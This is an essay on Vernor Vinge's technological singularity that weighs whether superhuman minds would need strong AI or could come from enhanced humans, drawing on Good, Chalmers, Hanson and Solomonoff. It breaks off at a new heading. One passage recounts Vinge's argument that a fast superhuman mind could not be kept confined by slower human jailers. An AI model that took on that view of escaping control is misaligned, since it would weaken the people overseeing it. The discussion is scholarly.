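# Vinge's technological singularity: strong AI or enhanced human intelligence?

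## Vinge's argument and the terms of the question

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human being, and those minds take over the work of invention. The world would then, the argument goes, change so fast and so strangely that earlier ideas about the future would be of little use. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the idea its name and its best-known form. Readers mostly connect it with artificial intelligence, and the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction singles out the moment when machine intelligence outpaces ours. Vinge thought superhuman minds might come from computers or from people with enhanced intelligence, and in 1993 he judged that amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier way. Whether his argument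 leaves both possibilities open depends on exactly what he claimed and on what "strong AI" means.

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, as he recalled in a 2001 interview excerpted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. It occurred to him there that if anyone ever made an intelligence equal to a human's, things would very soon be different, and in some sense unknowable, because the creative drive would no longer come from people. He published the idea in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In it he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and complained that a novelist who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Vinge (1993) made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*,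 a paper for a March symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

### The argument in four steps

The paper is an essay and not a proof, but its reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. Computer hardware keeps improving at something like its past rate.
2. At least one of several lines of research then yields an intelligence greater than human.
3. Once such an intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up, and its products include still greater intelligences, on a still shorter time scale.
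4. At that point the models by which people have foreseen the future fail.

The first claim is an extrapolation. Hardware had followed what Vinge called an amazingly steady curve for decades, and he based his dates on it, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the trend might end. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed. In that case, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work each new generation required. The world would have very powerful signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". The first two claims are therefore less independent than they appear in the list, because in Vinge's own account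 of failure, hardware stalls when machines never become clever enough to help design their successors.

Vinge supported the third claim with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would open a gap of the same kind between themselves and us. The analogy gives some support to the idea that problem-solving speeds up sharply whenever the search for solutions moves into a faster medium, but much less to the idea that each new kind of mind builds a better one. Humans have outpaced natural selection for a very long time and have not yet produced a more intelligent species. On this point Vinge wrote only that there "seems no reason why" progress would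 not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, so a positive argument has to come from elsewhere.

The transition would take hours or days in a hard takeoff and years in a soft one. Vinge leaned towards a hard takeoff. In a 2008 essay, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*, he argued that one was possible, partly because of the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm and partly, again, because of the rise of humans among the animals. But the four claims don't require a hard takeoff, and in 1998 Vinge said that he hoped for a soft one, which would be much safer.

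The word "singularity" belongs to the fourth claim, and it has misled people because in mathematics it often means a point where some quantity goes to infinity. Vinge meant a point where a smooth, simple model stops working and one needs a more complicated description. In the same 1998 replies, he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness and said he did not expect anything to become infinite.

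### What Vinge took from von Neumann and from Good

Vinge did not claim to have originated the idea. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to von Neumann that this progress was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge quoted the passage but noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, only very fast, while he himself considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity.

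Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence because, if technology advanced quickly while the minds in charge of it stayed the same, people would get what he called a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed. He had in mind the biologist Gunther Stent, who predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would end in a comfortable world, and who named transhuman intelligence as a development that would break his forecast. In 1998 Vinge applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. He agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology would not bring a singularity without superhuman intelligence, because the tools and design problems would grow so complex that progress as a whole would level off. This rules out many things that people have since called a singularity. A century of very rapid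 growth under human management, for example, would not count. The requirement is only that something be smarter than human, whatever it is made of.

The idea of a runaway increase in intelligence came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

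Vinge accepted that Good had captured the essence of the runaway, and objected only to the idea that such a machine would remain anyone's tool. But he also replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine" with "greater-than-human intelligence" and kept the conclusion, without commenting on the change. Good's argument works because the designer and the product are both machines, so a machine that is good at designing machines improves its own kind. The argument does not obviously hold for enhanced humans. A woman with a greatly enhanced brain might design better computers than anyone before her, but it would not follow that she could design a better brain.

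### The routes

In 1993 Vinge named four ways in which science might produce the first superhuman intelligence. In *Signs of the singularity*, Vinge (2008) added a fifth, which he called Digital Gaia, in which a network of embedded microprocessors (the small chips inside ordinary objects) becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. He had already remarked in the 1993 essay that our artifacts as a whole might seem to waken through ubiquitous embedded systems, and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed "fine-grained distributed systems" as a separate path.

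| Route in 1993 | Route in 2008 | Are humans part of the resulting mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | Superhuman AI in computers | No |
| Large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users | Humanity with its networks, computers and databases | Yes, a great many |
| Interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman | Intelligence amplification through human-computer interfaces | Yes |
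| Biological improvement of the human intellect | Direct improvement of the brain's own working | Yes, and possibly nothing else is |
| Not listed separately | Digital Gaia | No |

Vinge contrasted AI with intelligence amplification (IA), which means making people more intelligent through computers, networks and interfaces. Biological enhancement changes the brain itself, through genes, drugs or other means. "Augmentation" here covers both. Vinge never treated augmentation as a lesser outcome. Vinge (2010) spoke of technology with which we might "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and "become" refers to augmented humans.

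He also took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one of them has to work. The strength of that reason depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four routes has a one-in-four chance of success. If they are fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68 per cent. Now suppose that all four need hardware to keep improving, that this has an even chance of happening, and that if it does, each route independently succeeds half the time. Each route still has a one-in-four chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to ½ × (1 − (½)⁴), or about 47 per cent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

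Vinge's four routes all seem to depend on progress in computer hardware. He wrote in the essay that the first three depend on it in large part, and in a later reprint he added that the fourth, biology, does too, though indirectly. Four routes are still better than one, but a general stall in computing would hurt all of them.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two meanings of "greater than human" while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine a person confined at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. In one of the jailers' days, the prisoner would have about 2,700 years to find a way out. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster, and he guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

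Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. To illustrate this, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At the million-fold speed of the earlier example, those thousand years would take about nine hours, and the dog would presumably still know no arithmetic. Speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do, but does not make it capable of new kinds of thought.

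The example is persuasive for dogs, but it is less clear that humans have the same sort of ceiling, because people write things down, build instruments and divide problems among themselves. A very fast human with a library might go far beyond what any one person has managed. Vinge did not claim to know exactly what strong superhumanity would be like, but he expected it to be profoundly different from the fast kind, and he thought most speculation about superintelligence had gone wrong by imagining only the fast kind. He suggested that strongly superhuman beings would exchange thoughts at bandwidths far beyond speech or writing. They could also copy and merge pieces of a self, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem at hand.

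None of this favours machines as such. Vinge allowed in a parenthesis that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and *then* ran it fast. Rewiring the dog would enhance an existing mind, so his one illustration of how a mind might pass from the weak kind of superiority to the strong is a case of augmentation, though he did not suggest how anyone would do it.

### How unforeseeable? The exchange of 1998

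The fourth claim, that models of the future fail, soon drew criticism. Vinge had put it strongly, telling *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Elon University keeps the interview in a collection of early predictions about the internet. The economist Robin Hanson thought discussion of the Singularity was too unfocused to test the idea, so he organized a critical examination of it. As he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and in September 1998 anyone who wished to could join a two-week debate on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

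Vinge found this criticism unusual. In his experience, people mostly doubted that anyone could make a human-equivalent mind, but these critics mostly didn't dispute this possibility and instead attacked the claim of unknowability. Hanson objected that understanding has a threshold. Once a creature can think abstractly at a human level, it can also grasp the general nature of higher minds, though perhaps slowly. On that view, our position isn't comparable to a goldfish's, because a goldfish doesn't understand anything in the abstract.

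The programmer Hal Finney took the opposite view in the mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He accepted the comparison of humans to insects, but considered what insects can do. A butterfly has no understanding, but its instincts amount to a model of the world in which a person is a large animal to avoid, and that model is good enough for the butterfly's purposes. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have even prospered among humans. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman beings, at a level people can grasp, without following their thoughts.

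Finney's point shows that "completely" is too strong. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because the insects' models come from long exposure. Natural selection adapted fleas to living on mammals over millions of years, and even so their instincts don't prepare them for insecticide. People meeting the first superhuman mind would have no such history.

Vinge retreated to two points. He held that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. Vinge wrote that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be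 no deeper than a person. It would sit on top of an enormous unconscious apparatus that sorted and correlated information, and from outside the superhuman would look like somebody with extraordinarily good intuition. Such a being would be an extension of what people already are, and one can imagine it fairly well.

Hanson had also complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept clever people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke his fans for it. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

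That settled most of the dispute over wording. In *Singularity*, a post from the second day of the open debate, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally and turned to the question of timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine if they kept improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge was claiming that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson thought he had supported that claim with only an analogy, not an analysis. When Vinge restated his two points and added that they left the form of the later world wide open, Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle" and wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

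Hanson meant this as a complaint, but it is a roughly accurate description of the core claim. The modest version is also easier to defend. It requires a superhuman intelligence and consequences much harder to foresee than those of steam or electricity, but it does not require any particular speed.

Michael Lorrey, another participant in the debate recorded by Finney and colleagues, raised a further objection that bears directly on augmentation. He argued that the Singularity is a horizon that nobody ever reaches. If people's own intelligence rises as they approach it, they also see further, and the point where foresight fails keeps moving ahead of them. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would more properly regard it as a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. He expected a change on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, although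 augmented participants "might take it in stride". He also doubted that the same traveller would arrive on the other side, as a horizon implies. Calling a child merely an enhanced version of the four-cell embryo it grew from leaves out nearly everything of interest.

Whether the old models fail therefore depends on the observer. If the first superhuman mind is a machine, no human can foresee what follows, but if it is an augmented person, at least one former human may be able to. Whether the event counts as a singularity then depends on whose foresight is meant. For people who are not augmented, the two cases may look much the same.

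Damien Sullivan argued to Finney and colleagues that companies and markets are already superhuman, because no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and a chief executive's decisions rest on more prior processing than any one brain could do. In that sense the Singularity has happened, or we are living in it. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference dated it several centuries back. The objection is serious for the routes that count humanity and its networks as a single being, because Vinge gave no test for when a well-organised group becomes a mind. It matters less for the other routes, because a corporation still does its hardest thinking inside individual human heads, and a brain or a program that outdid the best of those heads would be something new.

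### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) for a thesis he rejected, that a computer running the right program would thereby have a mind and really understand. He asked readers to picture a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. Searle assumed that the man's answers would be good enough for people outside to take him for a native speaker, but argued that he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doing the same thing understands nothing either.

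Many later writers use "strong AI" in a second sense, to mean a machine that matches or exceeds human intellect in every area without a human as part of it. This sense concerns only the machine's ability and leaves open whether it understands anything.

Vinge's argument requires only the ability. A machine that understood nothing in Searle's sense could still start the runaway by designing better machines. Vinge did not separate the two senses. He wrote of computers that are "awake", and he listed Searle with the physicist Roger Penrose as critics who had made widely respected arguments against "the practicality of machine sapience". He conceded that if either critique were valid, we might never see a Singularity. The concession to Penrose is reasonable, because Penrose held that human insight does something no computation can do, which would limit what machines achieve. Vinge did not need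 to concede this to Searle, whose argument, even if valid, would not prevent machines from designing better ones.

The concession is also odd because neither critic had said anything against cleverer humans. If the impossibility of machine minds would be enough to prevent the Singularity, augmentation was never a fully separate route to it. The most charitable reading is that without machines to take over the design work, chips stop improving, and interfaces and networks stop improving with them. But biological enhancement would still be possible, and Vinge did not bring it up. In 1993 his confidence rested more heavily on machine intelligence than his list of routes suggests.

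Uploading, or whole brain emulation, is a borderline case. It means copying a particular human brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. In the 1998 debate Vinge said it had the advantage of avoiding most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible. He added that in its most conservative form it gives only weak superhumanity, meaning a person who thinks faster. An upload is a machine with human ability and no living human inside, so it meets the definition of strong AI. But nobody would have had to work out how to build an intelligence, and the upload might describe itself as an enhanced human being. The answer to the question can depend on how uploads are classified, so anyone who counts them on one side should say so.

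### Three questions in one

The question of whether the Singularity requires strong AI concerns the second and third of Vinge's four claims, and the answer differs for each.

Strong AI is not necessary for the first superhuman mind if any kind of augmentation can take even one person clearly beyond the human range. The open questions are how far biology and interfaces can take people, and whether the result would be superhuman in kind or only somewhat quicker and better informed.

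Good's argument for runaway improvement applies to machines that design machines. For humans to sustain a similar runaway without strong AI, augmentation would have to make people better at augmenting people, by a large enough step each time and without too long a wait between steps. Augmented people could also start the process and machines continue it. For example, a group of enhanced engineers might build the first strong AI, which would then improve itself. In that case, the Singularity would begin without strong AI but require it for most of what came after.

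Another question is whether strong AI is merely the more likely way to either. This stays open even if strong AI is not strictly necessary for either, because another route could be possible but take fifty years longer.

From 1993 to 2010, Vinge consistently answered no to the first question. He said very little on the second, because the phrase "still more intelligent entities" leaves open what the entities are. On the third, his emphasis changed. In 1993 he thought IA was the easier route. In September 1998 he remarked that it was foolish to bet, but gave Finney and colleagues a ranking. He put a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computing first. Second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of their software. IA tied for third with the slow merging of humanity and its machines into one organism.

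## The case that only machines can sustain the runaway

Vinge left open what the minds that came after the first superhuman ones would be made of. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that after an early stage they would probably not be biological. He restated I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

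He began with three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, with each step on condition that no "defeater" gets in the way:

1. People will create AI before long.
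2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of the subject. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so Searle's doubts about whether machines understand anything do not affect the argument.

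Chalmers offered two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a system of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to 26 commentaries with the same main title as his original paper, he took up Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's worry that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely. Only species that have evolved it can consider the question, so our own existence tells us little about the odds. He then relied less on evolution and mainly on brain emulation.

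### Extendible methods

Chalmers argued that AI would lead to AI+ if it were produced by an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming is usually extendible. Almost every program has room for improvement, so programmers who wrote a human-level AI would probably write a better one soon afterwards. If the AI came from machine learning, its makers could improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. Artificial evolution, which breeds programs through variation and selection, allows the same kind of improvement.

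Biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. Chalmers pointed out that better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies, though he allowed that genetic engineering might change this. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more faithful simulation only comes closer to the brain it copies, and a perfect copy of an ordinary person has ordinary intelligence. Researchers might then make the copy more intelligent, but the gain would come from modifying it rather than from the copying.

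This is awkward for the argument because Chalmers's main reason for expecting AI is brain emulation, which may not lead to AI+. He answered that emulated brains would help people find a method that does. They could work at high speed or in large clusters, and studying them would teach researchers a great deal about how thinking works. That seems plausible, but a generation of enhanced scientists might also find an extendible method, even if nobody knew how to enhance the scientists any further.

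The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed only a small extension, enough to get past the most intelligent human. He expected each new system beyond that point to think of new methods, and his argument from AI+ to AI++ does not use extendibility.

### The proportionality thesis

It uses what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a machine, AI₁, which is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, AI₁ can build something 10 per cent more intelligent than the best that people could build. Since people could build AI₁, the new machine, AI₂, can be 10 per cent more intelligent than AI₁. The same reasoning takes AI₂ to AI₃ and so on. If each system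 is more intelligent than its creator by a factor of δ, and I₀ is the human starting point, then after n steps

Iₙ ≥ δⁿ × I₀

Chalmers suggested that superintelligence might require, for example, a hundredfold increase in intelligence. That would take 49 steps if each step raised intelligence by 10 per cent, or seven if each step doubled it.

The argument depends on the step from AI₁ to AI₂. Without the thesis, AI₁ shows only that people once built a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. AI₁ might be no better than they were at building the next one, or the gains might shrink with each generation, a possibility Chalmers thought was perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

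Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it is the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This suggests that a little more ability can have a very large effect on what someone designs. But Turing did not design anything more intelligent than himself, so the example does not show even one step of the cycle. Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

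Chalmers showed that the thesis need not hold for intelligence as a whole. Any ability is enough if having more of it makes one proportionately better at creating systems that have it. In his example, a program that is good at programming can write one that is better at it, and the rest of the argument follows as before, provided that other useful abilities rise too. Human programming skill does not feed back in this way, because nothing a programmer writes improves the next programmer's brain. The corresponding human ability would be skill at enhancing brains.

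After a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience gave Chalmers a parody of the intelligence explosion argument, with teachers in place of machines. Suppose we trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of the job, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thought the comparison worth taking seriously. He doubted that any simple extension of teacher training would produce a superteacher, and he saw no reason why a teacher who is 10 per cent better should have pupils who are 10 per cent better. He also thought that in extreme cases the brain's capacity might make diminishing returns inevitable. The same limit could stop a chain of enhanced people, but only if enhancement leaves that capacity roughly unchanged.

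### The limit of a biological core

Chalmers accepted that enhanced humans could begin an intelligence explosion. The enhancement might be genetic, pharmacological, surgical or even educational. It might also come from implants, or from what he calls an extended mind, in which sophisticated surroundings do part of a person's thinking. An enhanced person might discover further enhancements that nobody today could find, and those might lead to others.

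He expected this to reach a limit because brains have a biological core. Biological processing probably has speed limits, and the brain's architecture may well limit what it can think. Past some point, systems without brains would probably be both faster and more intelligent. He therefore suspected that enhancement which keeps the core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion". Later stages would need entirely new systems, or people who had replaced the core. He imagined someone replacing the brain one part at a time until nothing biological remained. That person would then be an upload, so even this path from enhancement ends in strong AI.

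Much of this allows for augmentation, though his labels can obscure that. He took present-day humans as the baseline and defined people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial. A sufficiently intelligent person with an implant is therefore an AI+, and his premise that AI+ leads to AI++ applies to her too. Strong AI is a narrower category because it excludes systems with a human part.

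Vinge's opinion of the biological part was similar. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) granted that biological life has its virtues but wrote of intelligence amplification that "in this context, biological life doesn't have legs". He seems to have meant that the living half of the partnership could not keep going. He gave no reason there, but he came close to one in a comment on humanity and its networks. The human side of those networks stops at a few billion people, however good the connections are, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

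Of the two limits that Chalmers named, slow neurons would keep enhanced people from matching a machine's speed, but on Vinge's account extra speed gives only weak superhumanity. The brain's architecture matters more for minds that are better in kind, and there Chalmers wrote only that limitations "may well" exist. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom noted that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences, as a comparison of humans with other apes shows. He inferred that the far greater changes possible in machines would probably have more profound effects. But the comparison with apes also counts in favour of biology, because evolution produced that difference with ordinary neurons.

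### The speed explosion

The speed of thought also affects how long each generation of minds takes to produce the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described the extreme case in a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that human-level AIs then take over the work of designing computers. They also need two years for a doubling, but two years as they experience time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes a single calendar year, and the one after that takes six months:

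2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

An infinite number of generations fits into four years. But if the cycle does not shrink, or if any part of it has a fixed length, the total time grows without limit. The table adds a case in which the design work speeds up as before, but every generation also needs three months of manufacturing that nobody can shorten.

| Generations completed | Years, if the whole cycle halves each time | Years, if three months of manufacturing stay fixed | Years, if the cycle stays at two years |
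|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 10 | just under 4 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 20 | just under 4 | 9 | 40 |

With the fixed delay there is no infinity, but 20 generations still take nine years instead of 40. Chains of enhanced people would look more like the last column, because their neurons do not get faster and each generation has to grow up first if the enhancement is genetic.

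Chalmers treated the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, though they work well together. If each machine could build another that was twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. He did not expect this to happen literally, since physics sets limits, but he saw no sign that human brains are near those limits.

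Yudkowsky posted an even shorter version to the Extropians mailing list, and Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, raised two objections: computer power is not the same as smartness, and somebody needs to show that computer power would double every two subjective years. *Sustained Strong Recursion* addresses the second point with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers have to work with computers from 1998. The post leaves open how much their progress would slow, but calls it "way off base" to expect it to drop to something like the 1998 level. If that is right, the pace of chip design does not simply follow the speed of the designers' computers. The thought experiment is weaker evidence about a world in which the designers *are* computers, because Intel's engineers think at the same speed whatever computers they use.

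Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) said he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to be a technical argument. He said the scenario was not plausible, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as people. He still defended the feedback itself, arguing that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. His examples of minds that would start this feedback included uploaded humans and people improved by neurotechnology as well as AIs, so he was not claiming that it works only for machines.

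Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had already put the feedback into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and the machines that do the same work, and set it to 1 at the start. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers:

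dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The upper equation means that money buys researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The lower one means that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, as people were then doing. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

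The squared term makes c reach infinity at a finite date for any positive R. With R = 1, a year's spending at the original prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff put the date 4.62 years away. The wait is 11.11 years with R = 0.1 and 21.51 years with R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes it less than five times as long.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and the equations behind this one assume that computing will keep getting exponentially cheaper. He thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold in about 11 years, and compared the effect to receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, lasers and the rest of a century's inventions in a single year.

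The equations give a different result when the researchers are human. If money cannot buy more of them, c stays at 1 and computing improves at its old rate. If an enhancement programme adds the equivalent of, say, a tenth of the original community every year, c rises linearly. Computing then improves faster and faster, but c never becomes infinite. Under these assumptions, augmentation can accelerate progress, but it lacks the further acceleration that comes when the researchers are themselves the product that keeps getting cheaper.

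The machines in the model become more numerous, but none has to become more intelligent, so Hanson's remark about smartness remains unanswered. Chalmers argued that numbers and speed might be nearly enough. He asked readers to consider a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would be far faster than Vinge's imprisoned mind, with its million-fold speedup. Chalmers compared the gap between that being and us to the gap between a human and a dog, if not a human and a mouse. Vinge might still have called it weakly superhuman. But a being that does years of a research community's work in a second is hard to dismiss as one person thinking quickly, and its effects on the world could be just as hard to foresee.

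### What software has and brains lack

Much of the case for machines is that people can copy, edit and test software and give it more hardware, but can do none of this with a brain. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* surveys these and several related advantages.

The simplest advantage machines have is that they can be copied. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists quick and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, as long as there is hardware to run the copies. Solomonoff had earlier argued that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because its owners could transfer the contents of one memory to the other. Medical schools, by contrast, have to train every student from the beginning. Solomonoff thought people could build ten thousand duplicates of the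 first human-level machine in not much more than ten years.

Editing covers changes to the mind itself. Sotala mentioned better algorithms, new mental modules and changes to a mind's motivations. Such edits are easier to imagine in a program written by hand than in one that learned. As Chalmers observed when discussing values, the makers of a learned system do not directly control its final state, only its starting point, learning algorithm and training.

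That makes testing more important. Engineers can change one copy, run it on the same problems as the original, and go back to the original if the change was a mistake. A living brain has no identical copy for comparison, and an experiment on it may take years to show its effects and may do irreversible harm. Experiments on machines have a moral limit too, because Chalmers thought that if simulated minds are conscious, switching off a whole world of them would be a form of genocide.

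A program can move to a larger or faster computer, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that such a move would raise scientific output by much more than the added computing power. Scientists who collaborate have to share their ideas through speech and writing, but the parts of one large machine could have rapid access to each other in every detail. One machine with the expertise of two scientists should therefore do better than two scientists working together.

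The advantages in the list come from being software, so an uploaded human would have them too. People could copy, alter, test and speed up an upload just as they could a mind designed from scratch, even though plain emulation is not an extendible method.

### Necessary, or only faster?

If Chalmers is right, AI+ is sufficient for superintelligence, but that does not make it necessary. To show that it is necessary, he would also have to show that biological brains stop improving before they reach superintelligence. His remarks about the biological core support only the claim that beyond some point other systems would do better. Biological brains might fall behind those systems and still reach superintelligence.

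Chalmers's induction leaves room for enhanced people. He allowed the proportionality thesis to hold only for some class of systems, as long as each member can create a better member of the same class, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. If the class is enhanced human brains, they would have to keep producing better brains through 49 improvements of 10 per cent, or seven doublings. No one has shown that they could manage even a few such steps, and the fixed features of the brain are a good reason for doubt. But that doubt concerns the limits of biology, and only evidence about biology could settle it.

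The argument also depends partly on its deadline. In his commentary, Hanson proposed that existing sources of growth, such as the slow rise in IQ scores known as the Flynn effect, would eventually lead to superintelligence on their own. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. He was discussing a background trend rather than deliberate enhancement. Still, his reply works only because he wanted a result within centuries, and a slow route remains open if there is no deadline.

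Slowness does matter to Vinge's version, however, because he expected further intelligences to arrive "on a still-shorter time scale". A chain of enhanced brains that advanced at a constant pace could produce minds far above ours without being a runaway in that sense. People would have time to adjust between steps, and their models of the future might never fail all at once. Such a chain also seems unlikely to run for long before one of its members built a machine that could increase intelligence faster. The machine view is more convincing as a prediction that machines would take over the process than as a claim that only they could continue it.

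Whether a first stage would already count as the Singularity depends on which part of Vinge's description defines it. In the 1993 essay, Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, but later called the "intellectual runaway" its essence. In his 2005 talk, he described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect "that surpasses present-day humans", a phrase that mentions neither a runaway nor machines. Enhanced people could meet the definition with their biological cores intact if superhumanity is enough, but if a runaway is required, they would have to start one and might need machines to keep it going.

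Other writers have settled the matter by definition. Chalmers used the word "singularity" only for the intelligence explosion, so a few superhuman people who led to nothing further would not count. *Against the singularity hypothesis* addresses the claim that the general intelligence of *artificial agents* will grow through recursive self-improvement, which enhanced humans could not fulfil. Such definitions are a reasonable way to choose a subject, but they cannot show that Vinge's Singularity needs machines.

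Even as a first stage of Vinge's singularity, enhanced people would have to drive progress to a point where others could no longer foresee its results. Someone who scored slightly above the best human on every test would literally be greater than human, but the world might hardly notice. In 2010, Vinge expected less of enhanced people than his singularity requires. He thought that humans and their near-term enhancements would be able to keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them.

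## The case that enhanced humans would be enough

Chalmers suspected that people with biological brains could begin an intelligence explosion but not take it much further. Others have thought that people could keep raising their own abilities, with each improvement helping them make the next, without needing a machine that thinks for itself. Some wanted to improve the tools the brain uses, and others the brain itself. The idea of improving the tools is older than Good's essay on ultraintelligent machines.

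### From Ashby to Engelbart

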